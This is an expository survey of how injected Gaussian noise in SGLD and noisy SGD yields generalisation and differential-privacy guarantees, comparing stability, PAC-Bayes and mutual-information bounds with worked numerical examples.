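# Generalisation and privacy guarantees from injected noise in stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics and noisy SGD

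## Noisy gradient training and what a generalisation guarantee says

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) trains machine-learning models like stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for neural networks, but adds a little random noise to the model's parameters at every update. It belongs to a wider family, noisy SGD, which covers any such method with deliberately added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Because of the noise, the finished model is a random draw from a smooth probability distribution, and one can prove limits on how strongly that distribution depends on the training data. If it depends only weakly on the data as a whole, the model must perform about as well on new examples as on the training examples. Weak dependence on each single example protects privacy, because nobody can then learn much about one person's record by studying the model.

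Researchers have derived generalisation guarantees using algorithmic stability, information theory, PAC-Bayes and differential privacy. These approaches use different terms, but for noisy training all four rely on the same short calculation about Gaussian distributions.

### The update and where it came from

The weights of a model are the numbers that training adjusts. Write w for the whole list of them and d for how many there are. A loss function ℓ(w, z) measures how badly the model with weights w does on an example z, and the training loss is the average of ℓ(w, z) over the n examples in the training sample S. At step t, SGD picks a small random batch of examples (a minibatch), computes the gradient g(t) of the average loss on that batch, and moves the weights a short way downhill:

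W(t+1) = W(t) − η g(t)

The factor η is the step size. SGLD takes the same step and adds noise:

W(t+1) = W(t) − η g(t) + √(2η/β) ξ(t)

Here ξ(t) is a fresh list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, so the noise has variance 2η/β in every coordinate. The parameter β is called the inverse temperature, a name from statistical physics, and a larger β means less noise. With η = 0.01 and β = 50,000, the noise moves a typical weight by about 0.0006 per step. In a network with 1.6 million weights, that gives a total displacement of length 0.8 per step, about eighty times the length of the gradient step if the gradient has length 1. The gradient steps still have the larger effect over time because, unlike the noise, they keep pointing in similar directions.

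Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, wanted to reduce the computation needed for Bayesian inference, and were not seeking generalisation bounds or privacy. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution over the weights by the likelihood of the data to obtain a posterior distribution. The usual algorithms for sampling from a posterior needed the whole dataset at every step, which is slow when the dataset is large. Welling and Teh's update instead uses a minibatch to estimate the gradient of the log posterior, moves the weights by ε/2 times that estimate, and adds noise of variance ε.

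Their log posterior is a sum over all n examples, whereas β multiplies an average, so the ordinary Bayesian posterior corresponds to β = n. To derive this, let the loss be the negative log-likelihood, and let the training objective be the average loss plus 1/n times the negative log prior. The gradient of the log posterior is then −n times the gradient of the objective. Setting η = nε/2 makes the two updates identical, and the noise variance ε becomes 2η/n, which is the variance for β = n. A run is colder than the ordinary posterior when β is above n and hotter when β is below n.

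The square root in the noise term also comes from physics. As η shrinks, SGLD approaches a continuous process called Langevin diffusion, in which the weights move downhill on the loss surface while random noise perturbs them. The variance of the accumulated noise grows in proportion to elapsed time, which corresponds to the sum of the step sizes, so the noise added at each step scales with √η. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, explain that under suitable conditions this diffusion converges to a single distribution with density proportional to exp(−βF(w)), where F is the training objective. They trace the use of such noise in optimisation to Gelfand and Mitter (1991).

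Random minibatches are a second source of noise. As Welling and Teh point out, the variance they contribute per step is proportional to ε², while the injected noise has variance ε, so the injected noise dominates once the step size ε is small enough. Their argument for convergence therefore needs step sizes that shrink towards zero. Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, suspect that SGLD as run in practice never gets near its long-run distribution. This is the main reason much of the theory follows training step by step.

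### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is L(w) − L_S(w), where L(w) is the expected loss of weights w on a new example from the same source as the training sample, and L_S(w) is the training loss. A classifier that errs on 2% of its training images and 9% of new ones has a gap of 7 percentage points. The loss in a guarantee can differ from the loss that training minimises. Networks usually train on cross-entropy, a smooth substitute for the error rate with an informative gradient, while the guarantee concerns the error rate itself, which counts each example as 0 if correct and 1 if wrong.

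*Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes stronger and weaker guarantees by what each one averages over. A bound in expectation limits the generalisation gap averaged over possible training samples and the randomness of training. It is usually the easiest to prove, but it gives little assurance about a single trained network, since an average gap of zero is compatible with a gap of +10 points on half the samples and −10 on the rest. A high-probability bound holds for all but a small fraction δ of samples. Most PAC-Bayes bounds are of this type, though they still average over the randomness of training. A single-draw bound applies to the specific weights that one training run produced.

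All of these need a limit on how much the loss of fixed weights varies from example to example. The usual assumption is that the loss is sub-Gaussian with some constant R, which means that for every number λ the average of exp(λ(loss − mean loss)) is at most exp(λ²R²/2). Roughly, extreme losses are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. A loss between 0 and 1 always qualifies, with R = 1/2. For weights chosen before seeing the data, the chance that the training error on 50,000 examples understates the true error by more than one percentage point is then at most exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. This bound doesn't apply to trained weights, because training fits them to the same examples used to measure the training error.

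Any repair loosens the bound and can make it vacuous, meaning no better than what one knows without any proof. For example, an upper bound of 1.3 on the error rate holds for every classifier, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### Why counting parameters fails

The classical fix is to prove that the training loss is close to the true loss for all possible weights at once, so the guarantee holds for whichever weights training picks. The bound on the gap between the two losses then depends on how rich the model is, as measured by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that the model could label in every possible way. The bound is of order √(VC dimension / n), where n is the number of training examples. This works well when the model has far fewer degrees of freedom than there are examples.

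Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that it cannot explain modern networks. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained ordinary networks on the result with SGD and unchanged settings. There was nothing to learn, and the networks fitted the labels anyway. These are the results without weight decay or data augmentation:

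| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |

On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. The CIFAR-10 networks could also fit images of random pixels. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network can produce any labelling of n examples if it has 2n weights plus one for each input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has.

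The Inception network has a generalisation gap of 90 points on random labels and 14 on true ones. A bound that depends only on the architecture is the same for both runs, and it must be at least 0.90 to hold for the random labels, so it cannot explain the 14-point gap. Standard regularisers do not help much either, since Inception still fits the random labels with weight decay, although AlexNet does not. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) interprets the experiment similarly, concluding that these networks do not have a simple model class, even if one counts only their effective complexity. Why they still do well on natural data remains partly open, as Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026) acknowledge in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*.

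The experiment also tests guarantees that come from noise. A bound computed only from β, the step sizes and the number of steps has the same value for true and random labels if the two runs are equally long. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, hoped that the length of the run would separate the two cases, since random labels take longer to fit. But Zhang and colleagues measured a slowdown of only a small constant factor, so run length separates them only slightly. Letting the bound depend on gradients measured during the run is more promising. Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, found that the sum of squared gradients along the path is much larger when the labels are random. They also found that stronger noise made the random labels very slow to fit, so part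 of the protection may come from preventing memorisation. They note that when the true gap is 0.9, a correct bound that is loose by a factor of two is already vacuous.

### Ways to measure dependence on the data

Noise-based guarantees depend on how much the distribution of the trained weights changes when the data change, rather than on the richness of the model. The basic measure of this change is the KL divergence. For distributions P and Q with densities p and q, D(P‖Q) is the average of log(p(w)/q(w)) over draws w from P. It is zero only when P and Q are equal, it is not symmetric, and it is infinite if P gives positive probability to an event that is impossible under Q. It is useful because the probabilities of any event under P and Q differ by at most √(D/2), and because applying the same operation to draws from both distributions cannot increase it. For example, if the divergence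 is 0.02, the probabilities differ by at most 0.1.

The mutual information I between the weights and the training sample is the KL divergence between the distribution of the weights given the sample and their distribution over all samples, averaged over samples. It is zero if training ignores the data and infinite if the weights are an exact function of continuous data. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected generalisation gap is at most √(I/(2n)), where n is the number of training examples.

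Two training samples are neighbouring if they differ in a single example. The uniform stability of a training method is the most that the expected loss on any test example can differ between models trained on two neighbouring samples. The expected generalisation gap cannot exceed this value.

PAC-Bayes bounds the generalisation gap by comparing two distributions over weights. One must choose the prior before seeing the data, and the posterior is the distribution that training produces. Despite its name, the posterior doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule. The bound grows with the KL divergence from posterior to prior. In some later work, the prior can depend on part of the sample.

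The Gibbs posterior multiplies the prior density by exp(−β × training loss) and rescales the result into a probability distribution. It equals the prior at β = 0 and concentrates on the weights with the lowest training loss as β grows. With β = n and the negative log-likelihood as the loss, it is the Bayesian posterior that Welling and Teh wanted to sample. The Gibbs posterior is also the long-run distribution of Langevin diffusion, provided that the training objective includes the regulariser that matches the prior, which is ‖w‖²/(2βs²) for a Gaussian prior with variance s². *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to derive a generalisation bound that depends on the temperature and not on the training time.

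Differential privacy (DP) is the strictest of these notions. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring samples S and S′ and every set A of possible outputs,

P(output from S lies in A) ≤ e^ε × P(output from S′ lies in A) + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2.72. This ε is unrelated to Welling and Teh's step size, and this δ allows for rare privacy failures, not the fraction of samples for which a high-probability bound fails. The best-known method with this kind of guarantee is DP-SGD, a form of noisy SGD that also caps the size of each example's gradient.

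### The cost of one noisy step

Suppose two runs stand at the same weights w and each takes one noisy step, the first with gradient g and the second with gradient g′. Let Δ = g − g′. The next weights are Gaussian in both runs, with the same variance σ² in every coordinate, and their centres w − ηg and w − ηg′ lie a distance η‖Δ‖ apart. A draw from the first Gaussian is its centre plus σξ, with ξ standard normal. Writing out the two densities at that point and taking the logarithm of their ratio gives

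log ratio = η²‖Δ‖²/(2σ²) − (η/σ) ⟨Δ, ξ⟩

where ⟨Δ, ξ⟩ is the inner product. The second term averages to zero, so the KL divergence is the first term:

D = η²‖Δ‖²/(2σ²)

For SGLD the variance is σ² = 2η/β, and the cost of a step becomes

D = βη‖Δ‖²/4

The number of weights d does not appear in the expression because adding weights to the network does not make two runs that differ only along Δ easier to tell apart. This is how such bounds avoid depending explicitly on the parameter count. The expression is proportional to η rather than η² because SGLD adds more noise when it takes larger steps.

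Stability, information and PAC-Bayes arguments use only the average of the log ratio, while a privacy guarantee depends on its whole distribution. The second term in the log ratio is normal, with a variance of twice the KL divergence. Because this term has no upper limit, the ratio exceeds any cap e^ε for some very unlikely outcomes, which the allowance δ covers.

As σ goes to zero with Δ fixed, D goes to infinity, because each run ends at one exact point and the two points differ. Random minibatches do not prevent this, since they give each run only a finite list of possible points, and changing an example changes the list. *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2018) excludes plain SGD from its results because its proof needs independent noise in every update. Mou and colleagues illustrate the effect of noise with a loss surface that has two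 valleys and weights that sit almost on the ridge between them. Replacing one training example shifts the ridge slightly, and without noise that can send the run into the other valley. With Gaussian noise, the run may enter either valley with either dataset, and the replacement changes the probabilities only slightly.

### Adding up the steps

After many steps the distribution of the weights has no usable formula, so one cannot compute the divergence between two final distributions directly. The way round is to compare entire paths. The density of a path is the product of the densities of its steps, each given the steps before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and if both runs draw their starting weights from the same distribution, the start contributes nothing. This is the chain rule for KL divergence, and it gives

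D(final weights ‖ final weights′) ≤ D(path ‖ path′) = (β/4) × sum over t of η(t) × average of ‖Δ(t)‖²

The average is over paths of the first run. At each step, Δ(t) is the difference between the two gradients at the same weights, so there is no need to track how far apart two actual runs have drifted. The inequality holds because the final weights are a function of the path. As Li and colleagues observe, it also covers an average of the weights along the path. The drawback of this generality is that the bound counts what every step reveals, even though someone who sees only the final weights knows less than someone who sees every step.

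The bound depends strongly on the length of the gradients. Suppose training takes full-gradient steps with β = n = 50,000 and a total step size of 100, and no example's gradient is longer than L. Replacing one example then changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n. If L = 1, the divergence is at most 0.002, which limits the change in any probability to about 0.03. If L = 10, these limits rise to 0.2 and about 0.32, and if L = 100, the bound is vacuous.

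Minibatches are harder to analyse because the next weights follow a mixture of Gaussians, one for each possible batch. The simple treatment uses the same batch positions in both runs and averages ‖Δ‖² over the choice of batch. A batch of size b contains the replaced example with probability b/n, in which case the batch gradient shifts by up to 2L/b. The average of ‖Δ‖² is therefore up to 4L²/(bn), compared with 4L²/n² for the full gradient. The ratio is n/b, which is 500 for batches of 100 and n = 50,000. Li and colleagues compare the two mixtures directly and recover the full-gradient rate, but only for very small step sizes.

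### Which gradients each approach compares

The formula does not specify the second run. In stability arguments it is a run on a neighbouring sample, so Δ is the change in the gradient when one example is replaced. Differential privacy compares the same two gradients, but its guarantee must hold for the worst possible sample and replacement, and must control rare outcomes as well as the average.

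For PAC-Bayes, the second run generates the prior, so that run cannot use the data. In the simplest case it follows only the regulariser and the noise, and Δ is the whole gradient of the training loss at that step, which is far larger than one example's share of it. So Mou and colleagues get a gap that shrinks like 1/√n from PAC-Bayes and like 1/n from stability, but their PAC-Bayes bound uses the gradients that actually occur along the path, while the stability bound uses the worst-case L.

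Information-theoretic arguments compare the actual gradient with the best guess possible from the weights so far, without knowing the sample. Pensia and colleagues bound this difference crudely, as if the guess were always zero and the gradient always had its maximum length, so each step adds at most βηL²/4 to the bound. Negrea and colleagues instead use a data-dependent prior that predicts the minibatch gradient from part of the sample, and Δ is the prediction error.

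## Guarantees from stability

Stability arguments compare two training runs whose training sets differ in a single example. If the noise makes the two distributions of final weights nearly equal, no single example had much influence on the model, so a low training loss cannot come from memorising examples one by one. The proof that stability implies generalisation takes a few lines and holds for any training method, noisy or not.

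### Why stability limits the gap

Let S be the training sample z(1), …, z(n). Let z′(1), …, z′(n) be n further examples drawn from the same source, and let S(i) be S with z′(i) in place of z(i). Let ℓ(A(S), z) be the loss on z of a model trained on S, averaged over the randomness of training.

The expected loss on new data is the average of ℓ(A(S), z′(i)), because z′(i) played no part in training on S. The expected training loss is the average of ℓ(A(S), z(i)). Since z(i) and z′(i) come from the same source, swapping them changes no average, so the expected training loss also equals the average of ℓ(A(S(i)), z′(i)). Subtracting gives

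expected gap = average of [ℓ(A(S), z′(i)) − ℓ(A(S(i)), z′(i))]

Each bracket compares how two models trained on neighbouring samples perform on the same example. By definition, no bracket can exceed the uniform stability γ, so neither can the expected gap. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) gives this proof for randomised training methods. A bound on the average bracket would be enough for the proof, but uniform stability bounds the largest one.

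The stricter definition makes it easier to prove guarantees that hold with high probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, presents one such guarantee, by Feldman and Vondrák, for bounded losses. Li and colleagues point out that for noisy training this guarantee adds a term of order 1/√n to the expected gap, up to logarithmic factors. For n = 50,000, 1/√n is about 0.0045.

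### The baseline without added noise

Hardt and colleagues run ordinary SGD, with one example per step, on two neighbouring samples. They use the same randomly chosen positions in both runs and track the distance between the two sets of weights. They assume that no example's gradient is longer than L, and that the loss has smoothness s, meaning that gradients at two points differ by at most s times the distance between the points.

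Suppose first that the loss is convex, so that its surface is a single bowl without separate valleys. When both runs pick an example that the samples share, a step of size η ≤ 2/s cannot move the runs further apart. With probability 1/n they pick the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most 2ηL. Write τ for the total step size. The expected distance at the end is then at most 2Lτ/n, and since the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance,

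γ ≤ 2L²τ/n

For L = 1, τ = 100 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.004. If the loss also has curvature of at least μ in every direction, each step on a shared example brings the two runs closer together, and the bound becomes 2L²/(μn) regardless of how long training lasts.

Without convexity, a step can multiply the distance by 1 + ηs, and over a whole run the growth can reach exp(sτ). For s = 1 and τ = 10 this is a factor of about 22,000, which cancels most of the benefit of dividing by n = 50,000. Hardt and colleagues limit the damage by noting that a run usually takes many steps before it first meets the differing example. If the steps have become small by then, the distance has little room to grow. For a loss between 0 and 1 and step sizes of at most c/t, they prove that after T steps

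γ ≤ (1 + 1/(sc))/(n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(sc+1)) × T^(sc/(sc+1))

With L = s = c = 1 and 100 passes over 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.13. With s = 10 it is 29, which is vacuous. The schedule is also far from normal practice, since the first 1,700 of the five million steps account for half of the total step size.

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. For instance, *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* gives sharp upper and lower bounds for nonsmooth convex losses. But both original bounds are still used as reference points, for example in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026).

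### Fence-sitting

The exponential growth in the non-convex case comes from ridges like the one in Mou and colleagues' two-valley example. They call the problem "fence-sitting". Once the two runs enter different valleys, the distance between them no longer reflects how small the original change was. Mou and colleagues describe the random choice of examples as not smooth enough to solve this problem, which is why the bound for plain SGD needs such small steps.

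If added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ determines which side of a ridge the weights land on, shifting the ridge by δ changes the probability of either side by at most 0.4δ/σ. For full-gradient steps with η = 0.01, β = n = 50,000 and L = 1, replacing one example moves the next weights by at most 2ηL/n = 0.0000004, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0006. The probability therefore changes by at most 1 in 4,000. Mou and colleagues want the noise to be isotropic because noise in only a few directions might not act in the direction in which the ridge shifts.

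With injected noise, a proof can measure divergences between distributions of weights instead of distances between the weights themselves. A gradient step on a non-convex surface can move two points far apart, but applying the same step to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. The proof therefore doesn't need convexity or the smoothness constant s.

### The full-gradient bound

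For full-gradient steps, putting ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2L/n into the sum over steps from the previous section gives

D ≤ (β/4) × τ × 4L²/n² = βL²τ/n²

The limit of √(D/2) on differences in probability, known as Pinsker's inequality, also holds for the expected value of a loss between 0 and 1, so

expected gap ≤ γ ≤ L√(βτ/2)/n

With β = n = 50,000, τ = 100 and L = 1, the bound is 0.032, or about three percentage points of error. It applies directly to the error rate, unlike the bound of Hardt and colleagues, which requires a loss that changes gradually with the weights, whereas the number of errors changes in jumps.

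Mou and colleagues first proved a bound of this form, with a different constant, by using a differential equation to track the density of the weights. Li and colleagues gave the shorter proof, which uses the chain rule.

Mou and colleagues say that their result beats even the convex bound for plain SGD, because it grows with √τ rather than τ. For a fixed β, this is true once training is long enough that 8L²τ exceeds β. In the example, 8L²τ is 800, so at β = 50,000 the convex bound is eight times smaller, although it covers only convex losses. The 1/n rate also assumes that β stays fixed as the sample grows. At the temperature of the ordinary Bayesian posterior, β = n, and the bound becomes L√(τ/(2n)), which shrinks only as 1/√n.

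### What minibatches add

Mou and colleagues analyse SGLD with one random example per step. They use the squared Hellinger distance, which is half the integral of (√p − √q)² for two densities p and q. Like the KL divergence, it cannot grow when both distributions undergo the same operation. Let L′ be the greatest length of the difference between two examples' gradients, which is at most 2L.

The simpler proof considers two cases at each step. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs use a shared example and the Hellinger distance does not grow. With probability 1/n, they use the differing example and the squared distance grows by at most βηL′²/8. The average growth per step is therefore at most βηL′²/(8n), compared with βηL′²/(8n²) for the full gradient. The resulting bound on the gap is of order L′√(βτ/n).

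For batches of b examples, the same KL calculation gives D ≤ βL²τ/(bn). With batches of 100 and the other numbers as before, D is at most 1 and the bound on the gap is 0.71, compared with 0.032 for full gradients.

Much of this loss is avoidable. The simple proof compares the runs as if one knew which example each step had used, but someone who sees only the weights sees a blend of Gaussians, one for each possible example. If the noise is wide compared with the distances between their centres, the blend looks much like a single Gaussian, and replacing one example out of n moves its centre by only about 1/n of a step. In the Hellinger calculation, this effect appears as a negative term: the noise spreads out both distributions and so erases part of the difference between them. The simple proof throws the term away. By keeping it, Mou and colleagues recover the rate of the full gradient, provided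 that

ηβL′² ≤ ln 2

This condition means that the steps for two different examples lie at most 0.6 standard deviations of the noise apart. A run may begin with steps that are too large, at a cost of 2/n for each one. If the first k steps break the condition and the later steps have total size τ′, then for a loss between 0 and 1

expected gap ≤ 2k/n + L′√(βτ′)/n

A thousand large steps at the start add 0.04 to the bound when n = 50,000. A run with a constant step size above the limit stays in this initial phase throughout, and its bound is vacuous after half a pass over the data.

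### Gradients along the actual path

The constant L bounds the length of the gradient that any example could produce at any weights. Li and colleagues use a method they call Bayes-stability to replace L with the gradients that occur during training. They compare the training run with one in which a blank example, whose gradient is always zero, replaces a real example z. The two full gradients then differ only by the gradient at z, divided by n.

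To turn this into a bound on the gap, let Q(z) be the distribution of the final weights when one training example is z, averaged over all choices of the others. Let P be the same average with the blank example instead. Li and colleagues prove that for a loss between 0 and 1 the expected gap is at most twice the average over z of √(2D(Q(z)‖P)). The distribution P resembles a PAC-Bayes prior, since it depends on the source of the data but not on the training sample. Nobody has to compute it, because the chain rule bounds the divergence anyway. For full-gradient steps the result is

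expected gap ≤ (√2/n) × √(β × sum over t of η(t)G(t))

where G(t) is the expected squared length of a single example's gradient at step t, averaged over the training sample. If every gradient had the maximum length L, this would be twice the uniform-stability bound. The gain comes from gradients that shrink as training proceeds. In the running example, suppose the gradients have length 1 for the first tenth of the total step size and 0.1 afterwards. The bound is then 0.021, and most of the later training adds almost nothing to it.

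For minibatches, the constant √2 rises to about 4.1. The proof requires batches of at most n/2 examples and a step size satisfying ηβL² ≤ 1/100, so the condition still depends on L even though the bound does not. Li and colleagues offer three ways to loosen this condition: replacing L with the length of the longest gradient of any training example at the current weights, shortening gradients that exceed a chosen length, or allowing ηβL² to reach 1, which makes the bound about ten times larger.

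The same method covers momentum, Nesterov's accelerated gradient method and Entropy-SGD, which favours wide valleys of the loss. It also covers non-Gaussian noise, such as Laplace noise, as long as the logarithm of the noise density changes at a bounded rate. But the bound with measured gradients holds only in expectation. The high-probability version relies on uniform stability, so it depends on L again.

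### Differences between gradients

Even the gradients along the path overstate how much one example matters. If all examples have the same gradient at some point, replacing one of them changes nothing, however large that gradient is. *Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Exponential Family Langevin Dynamics* (Banerjee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that reflects this. It uses expected stability, which compares the run on S with the run on a sample in which a fresh random example replaces one of the old ones. This keeps the average that appears in the proof at the start of this section instead of taking the worst case over samples. The bound requires a limit on the loss's average square, but the loss itself can be unbounded.

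Their bound depends on the gradient discrepancy, which is the difference between the gradients of the old and the new example at the same weights. For SGLD with minibatches and a loss between 0 and 1, it has the same form as the bound of Li and colleagues, with the squared discrepancy in place of G(t) and a constant of about 3.2. At fixed weights, the average squared discrepancy between two independent examples is

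2 × (average squared gradient length − squared length of the average gradient)

The improvement therefore depends on how much of the gradient the examples share. If the average gradient is zero, the discrepancy term is twice G(t), and the new bound is no better than the old one.

In their experiments, Banerjee and colleagues found that squared discrepancies were usually two to four orders of magnitude smaller than squared gradient norms. By the formula above, a reduction of even two orders of magnitude requires the common part to make up about 99% of the average squared length. Such a large share is plausible early in training but harder to explain near a minimum, where the average gradient is small. Banerjee and colleagues estimate the discrepancy by resampling examples, which can give too low a value if the resampling misses a few examples with very long gradients.

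The condition on the noise also becomes milder. Let Δmax be the largest difference between the gradients of any two examples at the current weights, taken over the training sample and the replacement. For Gaussian noise, the theorem requires ηβΔmax² ≤ 1/4. Δmax can shrink during training, and one can estimate it from data, which is impossible for a constant that covers all possible weights and examples.

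Their other extension concerns the noise itself. An exponential family is a class of distributions whose log density is linear in a parameter, apart from terms that do not mix the parameter with the outcome. Banerjee and colleagues draw each update from such a family and use the minibatch gradient, divided by a noise scale α, as the parameter. Gaussian distributions give SGLD. A distribution on the two values +1 and −1 gives a noisy version of sign-SGD, a method that moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. In the noisy version, a coordinate with gradient g takes the value +1 with probability

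e^(g/α)/(e^(g/α) + e^(−g/α))

For g/α = 0.5 this probability is 73%, and as α goes to zero the method becomes ordinary sign-SGD. The guarantee holds even though the noise is discrete because, unlike in plain SGD, both runs can make the same moves from any given weights, and replacing an example changes only the probabilities of those moves. A larger α gives a smaller bound, but in the experiments it also made noisy sign-SGD settle at a worse solution.

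### The objection to Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of the loss, L, limits how fast the loss can change as the weights change. Negrea and colleagues argue that uniform stability depends so heavily on L that it is unsuitable for SGLD in modern machine learning. They write that L is prohibitively large for deep networks, and sometimes infinite. They also argue that uniform stability fails even for logistic regression with a single input.

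In that example, the model has one weight w, and its loss on an input x with label y = ±1 is log(1 + exp(−yxw)). The gradient can be as long as |x|, so no finite L bounds it unless the inputs have a known limit. Without that limit, the guarantee itself can fail, not just its proof. With η = 0.01 and n = 50,000, replacing one ordinary example by one with x = 1,000,000,000 moves the weight by about 100 in the first full-gradient step from w = 0, and no reasonable amount of noise would hide that change. In a network with several layers, the gradient for one layer also grows with the weights of the others. Gaussian noise can in principle make those weights arbitrarily large, so even limits on the inputs would not give a finite L.

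Gradient clipping is the most direct way to enforce the limit L on gradient length. If training shortens every example's gradient to length at most L before averaging, the full-gradient bound holds for any network and any data, with an L that the user has chosen. With L = 1, the example above still gives 0.032. Hardt and colleagues had already noted that clipping limits L in their own bounds. Clipping fits the noise argument better, because the KL calculation doesn't require that gradient steps on a convex loss never move two runs further apart, a property that clipping can destroy. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) lists a separate line of work on clipped SGD for convex losses. Clipping also changes the path that training follows, and a low L may slow training down or bias it.

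Li, Banerjee and their colleagues respond with bounds that depend on a typical gradient, or a typical difference between two gradients, rather than the worst case. These bounds stay finite for logistic regression if very large inputs are rare enough. But the guarantee holds only on average over training samples. It does not rule out a bad result on a particular sample, and it provides no privacy to a person whose record is extreme.

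Negrea and colleagues also object to the limit that Li and colleagues place on the step size, and the replies address this objection less well than the first. The table shows what the minibatch theorems allow if the longest gradient has length 1 and two examples' gradients can point in opposite directions, so that L = 1 and L′ = Δmax = 2.

| Theorem | Condition | Largest η when β = 50,000 | Largest β when η = 0.01 |
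|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | ηβL′² ≤ 0.69 | 0.0000035 | 17 |
| Li and colleagues | ηβL² ≤ 0.01 | 0.0000002 | 1 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | ηβΔmax² ≤ 0.25 | 0.00000125 | 6 |

At β = 50,000, even the least restrictive condition would require 29 million steps to reach a total step size of 100. Keeping η = 0.01 instead requires very strong noise. At β = 6, the noise moves a typical weight by about 0.06 per step, roughly ninety times as far as at β = 50,000. Gradients much shorter than length 1, or clipping to a smaller length, would relax these limits. Otherwise, a run with weak noise and ordinary step sizes must use either the simpler minibatch bound, with its slower rate of 1/√n, or full gradients.

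## Guarantees from limited information

Information-theoretic bounds do not limit the step size, so they cover the minibatch runs with weak noise and ordinary step sizes that the stability theorems with faster rates exclude. They use the mutual information I(S;W) between the training sample S and the trained weights W, which is small when the weights reveal little about the sample.

### The basic bound

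As Pensia and colleagues recount, Russo and Zou proposed bounding the gap by the mutual information, and Xu and Raginsky developed the idea. For a loss that is sub-Gaussian with constant R, the earlier bound for losses between 0 and 1 becomes

expected gap ≤ √(2R² I(S;W)/n)

The proof compares the real situation, where W comes from training on S, with an imaginary one where W comes from training on a separate sample and is independent of S. The mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distributions of S and W in the two situations. A standard inequality for KL divergence holds for any function g:

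I(S;W) ≥ (real average of g) − log(imaginary average of e^g)

Let g be λ times the generalisation gap. In the imaginary situation, the gap is an average of n independent errors with mean zero, so the logarithm is at most λ²R²/(2n). So I(S;W) is at least λ × (expected gap) − λ²R²/(2n) for every λ. This expression is largest when λ = n × (expected gap)/R², and substituting that value gives the bound.

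For a loss between 0 and 1 and n = 50,000, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 5 percentage points if the weights carry no more than 250 nats of information about the training set (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or 0.005 nats per example. At 2 nats per example the bound becomes vacuous. A network that has memorised random labels in ten classes exceeds this, because anyone with the images and the weights can recover every label, and each label carries log 10 = 2.3 nats. The bound is then at least 1.07, while Zhang and colleagues measured a true gap of 0.90. The same architecture trained on true labels can carry far less information. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, point out that I(S;W) depends on the model, the training method and the source of the data, while VC dimension and uniform stability each reflect only one aspect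 of the problem.

I(S;W) depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so we cannot compute it and must bound it from above instead. Injected noise makes such a bound possible.

### Counting the information in each step

Pensia and colleagues consider updates that move the weights by −ηF and add Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each of the d coordinates. F is usually a gradient, but the proof works for any F of length at most L. The choice of examples may depend on the data and on earlier choices, but not on the weights.

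The proof starts from the fact that processing cannot create information. The output W is a function of the path of weights, so I(S;W) is at most the information the path carries about S. The path depends on S only through the minibatches, so the information it carries about S is at most the information it carries about the minibatches.

The chain rule then splits the total information into one term per step. Each update uses only the current weights and minibatch, so each term is the information the new weights contain about that minibatch, given the previous weights.

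To bound one term, Pensia and colleagues treat the step as a message sent over a noisy line, which communication theory calls a Gaussian channel. The information that gets through is the entropy of the received signal minus the entropy of the noise. The received signal is the whole displacement of the weights, and its average squared length is at most η²L² + dσ². Among all distributions with a given average squared length, the isotropic Gaussian has the most entropy. Subtracting the entropy of the noise gives

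information per step ≤ (d/2) log(1 + η²L²/(dσ²))

Since log(1 + x) ≤ x, this is at most η²L²/(2σ²), or βηL²/4 for SGLD. The logarithm only helps if the gradient step is long compared with the total displacement from the noise, and in the earlier example with 1.6 million weights the noise displacement was eighty times longer. Adding up the steps gives

expected gap ≤ RL√(βτ/(2n))

where τ is again the total step size. With β = n = 50,000, τ = 100, L = 1 and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is 3.5, compared with 0.032 for the full-gradient stability bound. To bring it down to 0.1, β would have to fall to 40.

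In exchange, the bound covers any output that is a function of the path, such as the weights on it with the lowest loss. It also covers momentum. If one adds noise to both the velocity and the weights, the information bound doubles and the bound on the gap grows by a factor of √2.

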